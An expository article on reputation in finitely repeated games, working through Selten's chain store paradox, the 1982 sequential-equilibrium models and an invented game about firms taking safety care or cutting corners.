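# Reputation for safe practice without commitment in finitely repeated games

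## Repeated dealings, no binding promises and a known last period

In game theory, a player's reputation is what others believe about the kind of player it is, given what they have seen it do. Reputation matters most where promises do not bind. A firm that handles something dangerous for its customers often wants them to trust that it takes costly care, because that trust brings it business. But customers usually have to decide whether to hire the firm before they can see whether it took care, and once they have decided, the firm can save money by skimping. Economists call this problem moral hazard. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, describes it as the problem of a player who wants to commit to high effort but cannot credibly do so.

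Commitment here means the ability to bind oneself in advance to a plan of action. A firm without it might hope to rely on its record instead, taking care today so that customers expect care tomorrow. In theory, this can readily work when the dealings have no end in sight. In the simplest version of the theory, however, it fails when everyone knows which period will be the last, and much of the theory of reputation began as an attempt to work out why.

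### The reliance game

The reliance game is an invented illustration with as few moving parts as possible. It comes from no published paper, though it closely resembles games that economists use. In each period a new client decides whether to rely on a firm. If the client relies, the firm then either takes care or cuts corners. The payoffs are these:

| What happens | Firm's payoff | Client's payoff |
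|---|---|---|
| The client does not rely | 0 | 0 |
| The client relies and the firm takes care | 1 | 1 − a |
| The client relies and the firm cuts corners | 1 + c | −a |

The number a lies between 0 and 1, and c is greater than 0. Cutting corners saves the firm c and lowers the client's payoff by 1, from 1 − a to −a.

Suppose a client thinks the firm will take care with probability p. Relying on the firm then brings the client p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(−a) = p − a on average, and not relying brings 0. The client therefore relies only if p is at least a, so a is the assurance it demands. At p = a the client is indifferent, and we assume for now that it relies. From here on, a = 0.6 and c = 0.5, so a client relies only if it thinks the chance of care is at least 60 per cent, and a firm earns 1.5 by cutting corners and 1 by taking care.

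Game theorists call the single interaction the stage game. If it is played only once, a firm whose client has already relied on it gets 1 from taking care and 1.5 from cutting corners, so it cuts corners. The client can work this out beforehand, so it puts the chance of care at zero and stays away. This is the only outcome in a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans from which no player can gain by changing its own plan alone. Both sides get 0, although if the client had relied and the firm had taken care, the firm would have got 1 and the client 0.4.

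If the firm could commit to care and the client could see that commitment, the client would rely, and the firm would earn 1 per period instead of 0. The action a player would most like to commit to publicly is called the Stackelberg action (Wolitzky, 2024, *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*). In the reliance game that action is care, and the client would gain from the commitment too. *Reputations* (Samuelson, 2012) uses a similar example in which a firm chooses high or low quality and a buyer responds. Without commitment each side gets 1, but if the firm could commit to high quality, it would get 2 and the buyer would get 3.

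A firm that could commit to any mixture of taking care and cutting corners would commit to taking care with probability 0.6, just enough to keep the client. It would earn 1.2 on average, and the client's expected gain would fall to zero. Such a promise is hard to police because a single instance of cutting corners doesn't show that the firm has broken it, so the simpler promise to take care every time is the natural benchmark.

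A contract could bind the firm if it set a penalty larger than c for cutting corners and a court could tell what the firm had done. The reliance game assumes that no such contract is available. Clients instead have a record of exactly what the firm did each time an earlier client relied on it. A client who stays away adds nothing to this record, so a firm that nobody trusts cannot show how it would have behaved.

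### Working backward from the last period

Suppose the firm faces twenty clients, one after another, and everyone knows there will be twenty. The firm wants to maximize its total payoff over all the periods. It would take care early on, giving up 0.5 each time, if a good record earned it 1 or more from every later client.

We can test that thought by backward induction, which means solving the game from its last period to its first. If client 20 relies, the firm has no later client to impress, so it cuts corners and earns 1.5. Client 20 knows this and stays away, whatever the firm's record. The firm would give up 0.5 to take care in period 19 if that could persuade client 20 to rely, but nothing can. So the firm would cut corners in period 19 too, and client 19 also stays away. The same argument applies to client 18 and every earlier client, so no client ever relies. The firm earns 0 over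 the twenty periods, whereas a firm able to commit would have earned 20.

The game unravels in the same way with a thousand periods as with twenty, and for any saving c above zero from cutting corners, however small. Clients could not prevent this by threatening to abandon a firm that cuts corners. The worst they can do is stay away, which leaves the firm with 0, and the firm already expects 0 after the last period in which any client would rely on it.

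Backward induction has an odd implication for histories that should never occur. Suppose the first fifteen clients relied on the firm, contrary to the theory, and the firm took care every time. Client 16 should still stay away, because the induction uses only the periods that remain. Kaneko and Ishikawa (2023), in *A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox*, include among the method's postulates that players ignore the past and consider only the future. In the reliance game, fifteen observations of care therefore carry no weight against a deduction about what the firm will do next.

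### Selten's chain store

*The Chain Store Paradox*, a 1974 working paper by the economist Reinhard Selten that appeared in a journal in 1978, gives the best-known example of this conflict. It tells a story about a fictitious chain store, which Selten warned was a convenient way to describe a game, not a model of a real market. The store has branches in twenty towns. In each town, one after another, a local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. If the competitor stays out, it gets 1 and the store gets 5. If it enters, the store can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which leaves both with 0. Every later competitor sees what happened in the earlier towns.

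The store's position is like the firm's in the reliance game. A price war costs it 2 in the town where it fights, as care costs the firm c, and the only reason to pay is the effect on people who come later. By backward induction the effect is nil. The store will share the twentieth market, since 2 beats 0 and there is no one left to frighten; the twentieth competitor therefore enters regardless of the past; so fighting in the nineteenth town achieves nothing, and the argument runs back to the first. All twenty competitors enter, the store never fights, and it collects 40. (Later writers rescale the payoffs to suit themselves. For the induction only their order matters, as Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, points out.)

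Selten contrasted this induction with what he called deterrence theory, in which the store resolves to fight any entry in the first seventeen towns and to share the last three. If the early competitors believe it and stay out, the store makes 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91. Even if the store has to fight ten of them before the rest are deterred, it makes 41, one more than under the induction.

Selten thought the induction was valid but would not follow it himself. Kaneko and Ishikawa quote the passage in which he admits that he would choose deterrence if he played as the chain store, and reports his impression that most people are inclined to do the same. In his experience, mathematically trained people accepted the logic of the induction but refused to use it as a guide to practice. He called this a "disturbing disagreement" between the theory and plausible behaviour, and looked for an explanation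 in the limits of human reasoning. People can decide by routine, by imagining how events will unfold or by explicit deduction, and they may see what deduction recommends without acting on it. This is testimony from one theorist and the people he talked to, not an experiment, but it has remained persuasive, perhaps because readers can check it against their own intuitions. Wolitzky asks his students what entrant 101 should do in a game with a thousand entrants if the first hundred all entered and the store fought every one.

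Trockel works through a smaller case in which seven competitors trust the induction and enter, and the store fights all seven. If the eighth competitor and the next eight then stay out, the store will have earned 9 × 5 = 45 by the sixteenth town, more than the 40 it could have earned by sharing peacefully in every town. The fighting that looked irrational would have been profitable, so the eighth competitor can doubt that the store will share without doubting that it is rational. But Trockel needed a differently ordered version of the game to make this an equilibrium, and the induction still holds in Selten's own version.

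A chain store with a fearsome reputation rarely has to fight, because nobody enters its market, so its reputation costs little to keep. A firm with a reputation for care, by contrast, has to supply that care at cost c in every period a client relies on it, and each time it does so adds to its record.

### What the unraveling rests on

Four assumptions hold the argument up. Each looks harmless when it is written down, and none is easy to find satisfied outside a textbook.

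The game must have a last period, and everyone must know that everyone knows this. The exact date can be uncertain. Rasmusen notes that a game sure to end at some unknown point before a fixed date still behaves like a finite one, since the time left shrinks towards zero. If the game instead has a constant chance of ending after each period, there is no known last period from which to start the induction.

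The stage game must also have a single equilibrium, because the argument requires the last period to have the same outcome whatever came before. If the last period had a good equilibrium and a bad one, the players could choose between them based on earlier conduct, which would then have consequences.

The firm's payoffs must also be common knowledge: every client must know that the firm prefers to cut corners, every client must know that the others know it, and so on. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, identify this as the assumption on which the chain-store argument depends. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, report Milgrom's observation that the argument can fail even if every client knows the firm's payoffs, as long as clients are not certain that later clients know them. In the reliance game, client 3 may then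 expect the firm to take care in order to impress clients 4 to 20, and may rely on it for that reason, despite knowing that the firm prefers to cut corners. Kreps and Wilson call common knowledge of payoffs a very strong assumption for any real application.

Last, the players must be fully rational and must keep believing that the others are, even when they see evidence to the contrary. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, doubted that anyone relies on others' rationality when much is at stake. He asked people to imagine choosing between a sure sum and a gamble that depended on a sensible, anonymous stranger. The stranger could either leave both of them with nothing or take one dollar and give the chooser a million. A rational stranger would take the dollar, so the gamble should be worth a million dollars to the chooser. Most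 of the people he asked would have accepted a smaller sure sum.

Rosenthal concluded that players should treat each other's later moves as risks and assign probabilities to them. He considered a long game in which two players take turns to continue or stop, and supposed that a player is more likely to make the better move when the difference in payoff is larger. At the final move, stopping is worth 1 more than continuing, and the player stops with probability 0.9. One move earlier, the small chance that the other player will generously continue narrows the difference to 0.7, and the probability of stopping drops to 0.78. As the calculation works backward, this probability keeps falling, and continuing becomes certain well before the calculation reaches the first move. He argued that similar doubts would keep most of the chain store's competitors out. His numbers are made up for the example,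 as he more or less concedes, and his approach leaves open where a player's probabilities should come from.

### Types, beliefs and Bayes' rule

The models of 1982 keep the players rational but relax the assumption about payoffs by introducing types. A type is a player's private characteristics, which may be its payoffs, its beliefs or the plans open to it. In the reliance game, the firm can be one of two types. The ordinary type, which the papers call "rational" or "normal", has the payoffs in the table and chooses freely in each period. The committed type takes care every time a client relies on it. Samuelson suggests that the committed type may have different payoffs, which make it prefer taking care, or may simply follow one rule. The firm knows its own type, but the clients do not.

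The prior is the probability that clients assign to each type before play starts. The firm's reputation at any later point is the probability that clients then assign to the committed type. Milgrom and Roberts define reputation more broadly, as the beliefs others hold about a player's unknown characteristics and use to predict what it will do. With only two types, the probability of the committed type fully describes these beliefs.

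Clients update a firm's reputation by Bayes' rule. Suppose 20 of 100 firms are committed, so the prior is 0.2, and clients expect an ordinary firm to take care half the time in the current period. All 20 committed firms take care, and so do 40 of the 80 ordinary ones. A client facing a firm drawn from this group sees a 60 per cent chance of care, which is just enough for it to rely on the firm. If the firm takes care, it must be one of those 60, of which 20 are committed, so its reputation rises from 0.2 to one third. A firm that cuts corners must be ordinary, so its reputation falls to zero and stays there.

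How much clients learn from a careful act depends on what they expected an ordinary firm to do. If they had expected all 100 firms to take care, the reputation would have stayed at 0.2, and if they had expected no ordinary firm to do so, a single careful act would have raised it to 1. So clients learn little from good conduct when any firm would have behaved well, and a great deal when an ordinary firm would have been strongly tempted not to.

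What clients infer from care therefore depends on the ordinary firm's plan, which in turn depends on what clients will infer. Kreps and Wilson use sequential equilibrium, a solution concept that determines beliefs and plans together. It has three requirements. First, whenever players have to choose, they hold some belief about what they cannot see, here the firm's type. Second, those beliefs fit the players' strategies, by Bayes' rule wherever it applies. Third, from every point in the game onward, each player's strategy is the best it can do given its beliefs and what the others will do next. This must hold even at points that play should never reach, which rules out threats and promises that a player would not carry out.

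Bayes' rule does not apply after an event to which clients gave probability zero. If they were sure that both types would take care in period 5 and the firm then cut corners, applying the rule would mean dividing zero by zero. The theorist has to specify what clients then believe. In the reliance game, the obvious belief is that the firm is ordinary, since a committed firm never cuts corners. Kreps and Wilson make the matching choice for their chain store, where one peaceful response permanently convinces all later competitors that the store is weak. They admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary, though not every alternative would support an equilibrium.

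The counting example assumed, without justification, that an ordinary firm takes care half the time. In a single dealing it would never do so. With a prior of 0.2, the chance of care would then be 0.2, and a client who requires 0.6 would stay away. An ordinary firm takes care only if the trust it preserves is worth at least the 0.5 it gives up, which depends on how many clients are still to come. Kreps and Wilson analyzed this tradeoff for the chain store game and found that with enough periods left, even a very small prior is sufficient.

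## How uncertainty about a firm's type sustains safe practice

Kreps and Wilson worked independently of Milgrom and Roberts, and both pairs published in the same 1982 issue of the *Journal of Economic Theory*. Both papers kept the main features of Selten's game and added a small doubt about the store, but they differed in what the doubt was about.

### Two ways to doubt the chain store

In Kreps and Wilson's model, only the store knows its own payoffs. A "weak" store gets 0 by giving way to an entrant and −1 by fighting, much as in Selten's story. A "strong" store has these two payoffs reversed, so it prefers to fight. An entrant earns b if the store gives way and b − 1 if the store fights, where b lies between 0 and 1, so it stays out if it puts the chance of a fight above b. A market that nobody enters is worth more than 1 to the store, so a weak store gains more from deterring one entrant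 than it loses by fighting one.

What happens in each town depends on the probability that entrants give to the store being strong and on n, the number of towns left, including the present one. A strong store always fights. A weak store also fights for certain if the probability is at least bⁿ⁻¹, because giving way would reveal that it is weak and bring in every later entrant. Below that level, it fights only some of the time, at a rate that makes a fight raise the probability to exactly bⁿ⁻¹. Entrants stay out when the probability is above bⁿ and enter when it is below. In the last town, a weak store never fights.

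The paper's worked example has a prior of 10 per cent that the store is strong, and b = 1/2. Nobody enters until three towns remain. The entrant in that town comes in, and a weak store fights with probability one third. If the store gives way, the last two entrants come in unopposed. If it fights, the probability that it is strong rises to 25 per cent, and the next entrant is indifferent between entering and staying out. Even with a prior of one in a thousand, entrants stay out as long as more than ten towns remain.

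Kreps and Wilson describe another sequential equilibrium, with two towns and a prior of two thirds, in which even a strong store gives way in the first town because the second entrant would take a fight as a sign of weakness. They exclude such equilibria by requiring "plausible" beliefs, under which fighting never makes a store look weaker. With that requirement, play follows the path described earlier, except when the prior equals a power of b.

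Milgrom and Roberts keep the assumption that the store dislikes fighting. In their model, entrants believe there is a small probability that the store follows a fixed rule, either fighting every entrant or sharing with every entrant. A store that chooses freely has a private cost of fighting, drawn from a continuous range, and entrants differ in how much they can earn elsewhere. Because of these differences, no one needs to randomize. In each town, a store that chooses freely fights if its cost is below a cut-off, which falls as fewer towns remain. If a store has fought in several towns, its reputation is the entrants' inference that it either follows the fighting rule or has a cost below the lowest cut-off it has faced.

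The cut-off in each town depends on how many towns remain, not on how many there were at the start, so a longer game ends the same way as a short one. Milgrom and Roberts also prove that their equilibrium is the only sequential one, with no added condition on beliefs. They show that the number of entrants a store that always fights will face is limited, however many towns there are. Suppose every entrant can earn at least three quarters as much by staying out as by entering unopposed, and earns nothing if the store fights. The store will then face at most four entrants if the probability that it follows the fighting rule is about one in a thousand, nine if it is one in a million, and fourteen if it is one in a billion.

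### Solving the reliance game

The same method solves the reliance game and the store's game, although the firm pays to look careful and the store pays to look fierce. From here on, p is the firm's reputation and n is the number of periods left, including the current one. Once a firm has cut corners, clients know it is ordinary, so none relies on it again and it earns 0 from then on.

With one period left, an ordinary firm cuts corners. The client's chance of receiving care is then p, so the client relies on the firm if p is above a.

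Suppose two periods remain and the current client has relied on the firm. An ordinary firm that cuts corners gets 1 + c now and nothing later. If it takes care, it gets 1 now and, provided the last client relies on it, 1 + c in the last period. Taking care therefore means giving up c now, which is worthwhile if it secures the last client.

When p is above a, taking care secures the last client, so an ordinary firm takes care for certain. Clients expect both types to take care, so seeing care leaves p unchanged, and the last client relies on the firm.

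When p is below a, the ordinary firm cannot be certain to take care or certain to cut corners in equilibrium. If clients expected every ordinary firm to take care, a careful act would leave the reputation at p, the last client would stay away, and the firm would have spent c for nothing. If clients expected every ordinary firm to cut corners, one careful act would prove the firm committed, and any ordinary firm would want to perform it. So the ordinary firm has to randomize, which it will do only if both actions are equally profitable. This requires the last client to be undecided, which happens only when the reputation is exactly a.

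This condition determines the odds. Let s be the probability that an ordinary firm takes care. By Bayes' rule, a careful act raises the reputation to p/(p + (1 − p)s). Setting this equal to a gives

s = p(1 − a) / ((1 − p)a).

The client with two periods left then expects care with total probability p + (1 − p)s = p/a. That client relies if p/a is above a, which means p is above a².

The last client relies with the probability r that makes an ordinary firm indifferent between taking care and not. Care costs the firm c and brings an expected return of r(1 + c) from the last client, so the firm is indifferent when r = c/(1 + c), which is one third if c = 0.5. We must now drop the opening example's assumption that an undecided client always relies, because under it an ordinary firm would be certain to take care, and a careful act would no longer raise its reputation.

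Each earlier period repeats the argument, with aⁿ⁻¹ in place of a. The full solution has three rules:

- A client relies if p is above aⁿ and stays away if p is below it. A client exactly at the threshold relies with probability c/(1 + c).
- With at least two periods left, an ordinary firm whose client relies takes care for certain if p is at least aⁿ⁻¹.
- If p is lower than that, the ordinary firm takes care with probability p(1 − aⁿ⁻¹)/((1 − p)aⁿ⁻¹), and a careful act raises its reputation to aⁿ⁻¹.

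In the last period aⁿ⁻¹ equals 1, so the probability in the third rule becomes 0, as it should. The rules are also consistent from one period to the next. A firm at the threshold has a c/(1 + c) chance that the next client relies on it, and it can then earn 1 + c by cutting corners. Its expected future payoff is therefore c, which equals the cost of the care it took to reach the threshold. Since the reasoning rules out every alternative at each step, this is the only sequential equilibrium unless the prior equals a power of a.

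The thresholds do not depend on the saving c, because a single later client who relies is worth 1 + c to the firm, which is always more than c. This would change if the firm cared little about the future. With a discount factor d, the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period, an ordinary firm takes care only if d(1 + c) is at least c. If c = 0.5, d must be at least one third. A less patient firm cuts corners the first time anyone relies on it. Kreps and Wilson likewise find that a weak store that discounts heavily gives way at the first entry.

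Kreps and Wilson admit that assuming a single lapse destroys a reputation favours their result. They think a more fragile reputation is more powerful, because a player with more to lose from one slip has more reason to avoid it. In the reliance game, that fragility depends on clients seeing exactly what the firm did, which is a demanding assumption for safety practice.

### Twenty clients

Suppose the prior is 0.05, the game lasts twenty periods, c = 0.5 and, to keep the arithmetic simple, a client demands only even odds, so that a = 0.5. The prior then lies between the fourth power of a, 0.0625, and the fifth, 0.03125. Clients therefore rely for certain while at least five periods remain, and an ordinary firm takes care for certain while at least six remain.

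| Period | Firm's reputation at the start | Chance that the client relies | Chance that an ordinary firm takes care, if the client relies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 15 | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| 16 | 5% | 100% | 79% |
| 17 | 6.25% | 33% | 47% |
| 18 | 12.5% | 33% | 43% |
| 19 | 25% | 33% | 33% |
| 20 | 50% | 33% | 0% |

The last four rows assume that every earlier client relied and that the firm took care each time.

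To illustrate the end phase, suppose 50 of 1,000 firms are committed. All 1,000 take care in each of the first fifteen periods. In period 16, 750 of the 950 ordinary firms take care and 200 cut corners, which leaves 800 firms with clean records. If clients kept relying on them, the number of clean records would fall to 400, then 200, then 100, and in the last period to the 50 committed firms. The number halves each time because clients in those periods face exactly even odds of care, the lowest odds they will accept.

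After fifteen careful periods, the firm's reputation is still at its initial 5 per cent. Clients rely on the firm anyway because they expect both types to be careful in these periods. A long clean record from the early periods is therefore no evidence that the firm will be careful at the end. Only care in the end phase separates the types, and clients see that care only if they keep relying on the firm.

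The client in period 17 relies on the firm with probability one third. If that client stays away, the firm's reputation remains at 6.25 per cent while the next client requires at least 12.5 per cent, so nobody relies on the firm again. A committed firm suffers from this as much as an ordinary one. Although it takes care in every period, it has only a 1 in 81 chance of having a client in period 20.

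In the end phase, each side randomizes with probabilities that keep the other side undecided. The probability that clients rely on the firm therefore depends on how much the firm saves by cutting corners, and the probability that the firm takes care depends on how much assurance clients demand. Hardly anyone chooses a contractor or a safety budget this way, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the order of events. Milgrom and Roberts's model gives some support for this reading, since it produces a similar ending from private differences in cost, without anyone randomizing.

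An ordinary firm earns 16.5 over the twenty periods, made up of 1 in each of the first fifteen and the equivalent of 1.5 in total over the last five. It would have earned 20 if it could commit, and 0 if clients had been certain that it was ordinary. With clients seeing a one-in-twenty chance that it is not ordinary, the firm therefore earns more than four fifths of what it would with commitment.

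With 100 clients instead, an ordinary firm is certain to take care in the first 95 periods, and the last five are the same as in the table. Extra periods lengthen the careful phase but don't change the end phase, because every threshold depends only on the number of periods left. The end phase lasts n periods, where n is the smallest number for which aⁿ is below the prior p. That length is roughly log p divided by log a, the same ratio Wolitzky gives for the chain store. With a = 0.5, halving the prior makes the end phase one period longer, and a prior of one in a thousand gives an end phase of ten periods.

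For any prior above zero, the firm's average payoff per period approaches 1 as the number of clients grows, which is the payoff it would get by committing to care. If the prior is exactly zero, the average is 0 for any number of clients, and this jump resolves Selten's paradox.

### Clients who demand more assurance

A 50% chance that a firm takes care would satisfy few people with much to lose. In the reliance game, a client's possible loss is 19 times its possible gain when a = 0.95, and 99 times when a = 0.99. Activities with rare but severe accidents have values of a this high.

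The table shows how higher demands change the solution. The middle column keeps the prior at 5 per cent and gives the number of periods that must remain for any client to rely on the firm. The last column fixes the game at twenty periods and gives the level the prior must exceed for the firm to win its first client.

| Assurance demanded (a) | Periods that must remain, with a 5% prior | Prior the firm must exceed, with 20 periods |
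|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | about one in a million |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1.2% |
| 0.95 | 59 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 299 | 82% |

The reason is how fast a reputation can grow. The last client will consider relying only if the firm's reputation has reached a, so the reputation has to climb from 5 per cent to a during the end phase. But clients who rely already expect care with probability at least a, which limits how much they learn from seeing it. One careful act can multiply the reputation by at most 1/a. When a is 0.5, the reputation can double each time. When a is 0.99, it can grow by only about 1 per cent of its current value each time, and the climb takes almost 300 periods.

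When a is close to 1, the number of periods needed is about ln(1/p)/(1 − a). With a prior of 5 per cent, that is about 3 divided by the chance of corner-cutting that clients will tolerate. A tolerance of one in a thousand therefore requires about 3,000 periods, ten times as many as a tolerance of one in a hundred. The prior matters much less. Halving it to 2.5 per cent adds about 69 periods when a is 0.99.

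Demanding clients also change the end phase, which then brings very little corner-cutting and does harm mainly through lost trade. Suppose there are 1,000 of them with a = 0.99 and a prior of 5 per cent. The first 702 rely on the firm, and it takes care with nearly all of them. If c is still 0.5, the next client relies with probability one third, and the first refusal ends the business for good. So trust usually collapses with almost 300 periods to go, when an ordinary firm would still have taken care about 99 times in 100.

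When a chain store's reputation falls below the threshold, an entrant comes in, which gives a weak store an opportunity to fight and rebuild its reputation. In the example, one fight raised it from 10 to 25 per cent. A firm in the reliance game has no such opportunity, because clients stay away when its reputation is below the threshold. With twenty periods, a prior of 5 per cent and a = 0.95, the firm never wins its first client, even if it is committed.

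### A patient firm and clients who come once

All the results so far come from solving the game completely, with exactly two types and a last period. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) find a lower bound on the payoff of a long-lived player facing opponents who each play once, without solving the game. Suppose there is some positive prior probability, however small, that this player always takes the Stackelberg action, the one it would most like to commit to. Then in every Nash equilibrium, its average payoff has a lower bound that approaches the full commitment payoff as its discount factor approaches 1.

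Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, illustrate the result with a firm that chooses high or low effort while its customer chooses between a customized and a standard product. High effort earns the firm 2 if the customer chooses the customized product and 0 otherwise. Low effort earns it 1 more in either case. Customers prefer the customized product only if they think high effort is more likely than not. If everyone knows the firm's payoffs, a patient firm in an infinitely repeated game can earn any average payoff from 1 to 2, where 2 is what it would earn by committing to high effort.

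If the prior probability that a firm always makes a high effort is 5 per cent, an ordinary firm can benefit from copying that behaviour. Whenever customers put the chance of high effort at 50 per cent or less, seeing high effort at least doubles the firm's reputation. A reputation that starts at 5 per cent can double only four times before passing 100 per cent. Customers therefore refuse the customized product in at most four periods, and the firm earns 2 in every other period. Even if all four come at the start, a firm with a discount factor of 0.99 averages 1.92. With a prior of one in a thousand, there can be nine such periods, and the average is still 1.83. Since an ordinary firm can always copy the high-effort firm, no equilibrium can give it a lower average.

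The argument does not depend on there being a last period, and it works even if customers think the firm could be one of many other committed types. Wolitzky adds that customers only have to expect the firm to take the committed type's action, as clients did in the first fifteen periods of the twenty-client example. They need not become convinced that the firm is committed.

But the argument needs customers to see the firm's effort whatever they choose. Levine and Fudenberg warn that their result has to change when the players do not move simultaneously, because different plans of the long-lived player may then look the same to others. For example, when no client relies on the firm, nobody can see whether it would have taken care or cut corners. Mailath and Samuelson study a "purchase game" with the same order of moves as the reliance game. The customer decides whether to buy, and then the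 firm chooses its effort. When this game has no last period, it has an equilibrium in which the firm earns 0, even though customers give some probability to the type that always makes a high effort. Customers stay away because they doubt that the firm would make the effort, and while they stay away they see nothing that would change their minds.

When clients have a small doubt about the firm's type and the prior is above aⁿ at the start, the finite reliance game cannot have an outcome in which trust never begins, because backward induction from the known last period determines what each client will do. When clients are sure of the firm's payoffs, the same backward induction rules out trust.

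Guaranteeing what the firm earns also does not guarantee what it does. Li and Pei (2021), in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, study how often an ordinary, very patient firm takes the Stackelberg action when each client comes only once, both sides move simultaneously and every action is recorded. They find that this frequency, with earlier periods weighted more heavily, can lie anywhere between a minimum and 100 per cent. Two conditions determine the minimum. Clients must be willing to act as they do given the firm's behaviour, and the firm must earn at least its commitment payoff, because it could get about that much by imitating the committed type.

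Applied to the payoffs of the reliance game, their method gives a/(1 + c(1 − a)) as the minimum share of periods in which the firm takes care. With the opening values of a = 0.6 and c = 0.5, this is one half. Suppose that clients rely in five periods out of six and that the firm takes care in 60 per cent of those, just enough to keep them relying. The firm averages 1.2 in those periods and 0 in the rest, which comes to 1 overall, the same as if it had committed to care, although it takes care only half the time. The clients' expected gain is zero, compared with 0.4 under a commitment to constant care. The bound on the firm's payoff therefore does not guarantee that clients gain anything from the relationship.

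Li and Pei note that a single firm's history cannot be used to test these frequencies, because they are averages over random play. They suggest studying a chain with many markets, where customers in one market do not hear about the others, and using how often it takes each action across markets to estimate the probabilities with which it chooses them.

In their model, more demanding customers make the firm behave better. Raising a from 0.6 to 0.95 lifts the minimum frequency of care from 50 to 93 per cent. Li and Pei conclude that a policymaker could induce more effort by taxing purchases of the high-end product or subsidizing the low-end one, since customers would then want more assurance before choosing the high-end product. In the entry game, they find that a subsidy to entrants makes the store fight more often as long as some chance of a fight can still deter entry. If the subsidy is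 slightly larger than that, every entrant comes in and the store stops fighting. The finite reliance game has a similar limit, which clients can reach sooner. With twenty periods and a prior of 5 per cent, an ordinary firm is certain to take care for the first six periods if clients demand 80 per cent assurance, but clients who demand 95 per cent never rely on it.

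## Restraint between two players who both last

The chain store and the firm in the reliance game face opponents who each play only once and so have no future payoffs to protect. When two firms keep meeting, each can respond later to what the other does now. Neighbours on an industrial site are in this position, as are rival developers tempted to skimp on safety to release first.

Suppose two chemical firms, North and South, run plants side by side, and an accident at either plant damages both. In each period, the firms choose at the same time whether to take care or cut corners, and then each sees what the other did. North's payoff comes first in each cell.

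| | South takes care | South cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| North takes care | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| North cuts corners | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cutting corners always raises a firm's own payoff by 1 and lowers its neighbour's by 5. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm does better by cutting corners (defecting) whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that both take care (cooperate) than that both cut corners. The story about chemical plants is invented, but the payoffs come from Weinstein and Yildiz (2016), *Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games*.

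If everyone knows the payoffs and the last period, cooperation unravels as before. Over 100 periods each firm earns 100, whereas mutual care would have earned it 500. Mailath (2007) notes in *Reputation Effects* that constant defection is the only outcome even in Nash equilibrium, so the result does not depend on ruling out empty threats.

### A neighbour who might play tit-for-tat

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) assume that South assigns a small prior probability to North being a committed type that can only play tit-for-tat. This type takes care in the first period and then copies South's previous move. Otherwise North is ordinary, and everyone knows that South is ordinary. The paper proves that in every sequential equilibrium, the number of periods in which either firm cuts corners stays below a limit that depends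 on the payoffs and the prior but not on the length of the game.

Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, shows why a small chance can matter so much. In his version, mutual cooperation gives each player 5, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 10 while the other loses 5. The game lasts 10,001 periods, and there is a 1 per cent chance that one player is a "grim" type, who cooperates until the first defection and defects from then on. Suppose that player, if not grim, defects every period. The opponent expects only 0.1 from defecting throughout but about 495 from starting out cooperatively, because doing so is worth 50,010 if the player is grim.

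An ordinary player would not defect every time, so the proof has to allow for whatever it does instead. Kreps and colleagues do this by working out what each firm can guarantee itself. Play near the end is very complicated, so they do not solve the game.

Payoffs here are gains over the 1 that each firm gets when both cut corners. Mutual care is worth 4 to each firm, and a firm that cuts corners alone gains 5 while its neighbour loses 1. Let q be the probability that South currently assigns to tit-for-tat, and n the number of periods left.

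An ordinary North reveals that it is ordinary as soon as it does something that tit-for-tat would not. Both firms then know they are in the ordinary game, backward induction applies, and neither gains anything more. So after South cuts corners, an ordinary North does the same in the next period, because taking care would reveal its type and gain it nothing. The only departure from tit-for-tat that could tempt it is cutting corners just after South has taken care.

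South can always play cautiously, taking care until North first cuts corners and then cutting corners to the end. This plan gains 4n against tit-for-tat and loses at most 1 against an ordinary North, so South can expect at least 4qn − 1. If South has just cut corners, it must first face one period of retaliation, and the guarantee falls to 4q(n − 1) − 2.

An ordinary North can share in these gains by playing tit-for-tat. The two firms' totals then never differ by more than 6, because South can profit from only one unanswered lapse at a time. North can therefore count on at least 4q(n − 1) − 8.

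Now suppose South has just taken care and North is thinking of cutting corners. North would gain at most 5, and nothing afterwards. Taking care costs it at most 1 now and leaves it with at least 4q(n − 2) − 8 from the next period on. So North takes care for certain whenever

n > 2 + 3.5/q.

The threshold is 72 periods with a prior of 5 per cent and 352 with a prior of 1 per cent. Until then an ordinary North behaves exactly like the committed type, so South learns nothing from its conduct and q stays at the prior.

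In these early periods South is in effect playing against tit-for-tat. It gains 1 from each lapse and then loses 5 when North responds. Some equilibria may still contain a few lapses, but too many would leave South worse off than its cautious plan would. With a 5 per cent prior, there are at most about 220 periods in which either firm cuts corners, whether the game lasts a thousand periods or a million. If we exclude equilibria that another equilibrium improves on, neither firm cuts corners until at most 73 periods remain.

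The length of the game stops mattering because North can gain at most 5 by exploiting South, while the amount it risks losing grows with every period still to come. Once enough periods remain for the possible loss to exceed the gain, adding more periods at the start does not affect what happens near the end.

The limit is loose. Kreps and colleagues point out that in one case where South is certain to be facing tit-for-tat, their formula allows defection in the last ten periods, although South would defect only in the final one. In the reliance game, halving the prior made the end phase one period longer for clients who wanted even odds. Halving it here roughly doubles the limit, but the true end phase may be much shorter, which matters when comparing the two results.

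Doubt about what South knows can also sustain restraint, even when South knows North's type. Kreps and colleagues sketch a case in which North is ordinary and South knows it, but North is not sure that South knows. North then plays tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving South, and South pretends to be deceived because it profits too. The same reasoning extends to further layers of doubt about who knows what, so both firms can know the truth and still take care until near the end, as long as the truth is not common knowledge. The paper states these extensions without full proofs.

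### Why constant care earns nothing here

In the reliance game, the committed type took care every time. Weinstein and Yildiz observe that such a type has no effect on ordinary players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If South were 99 per cent sure that North would always take care, South's best plan would be to cut corners in every period and collect about 6 each time.

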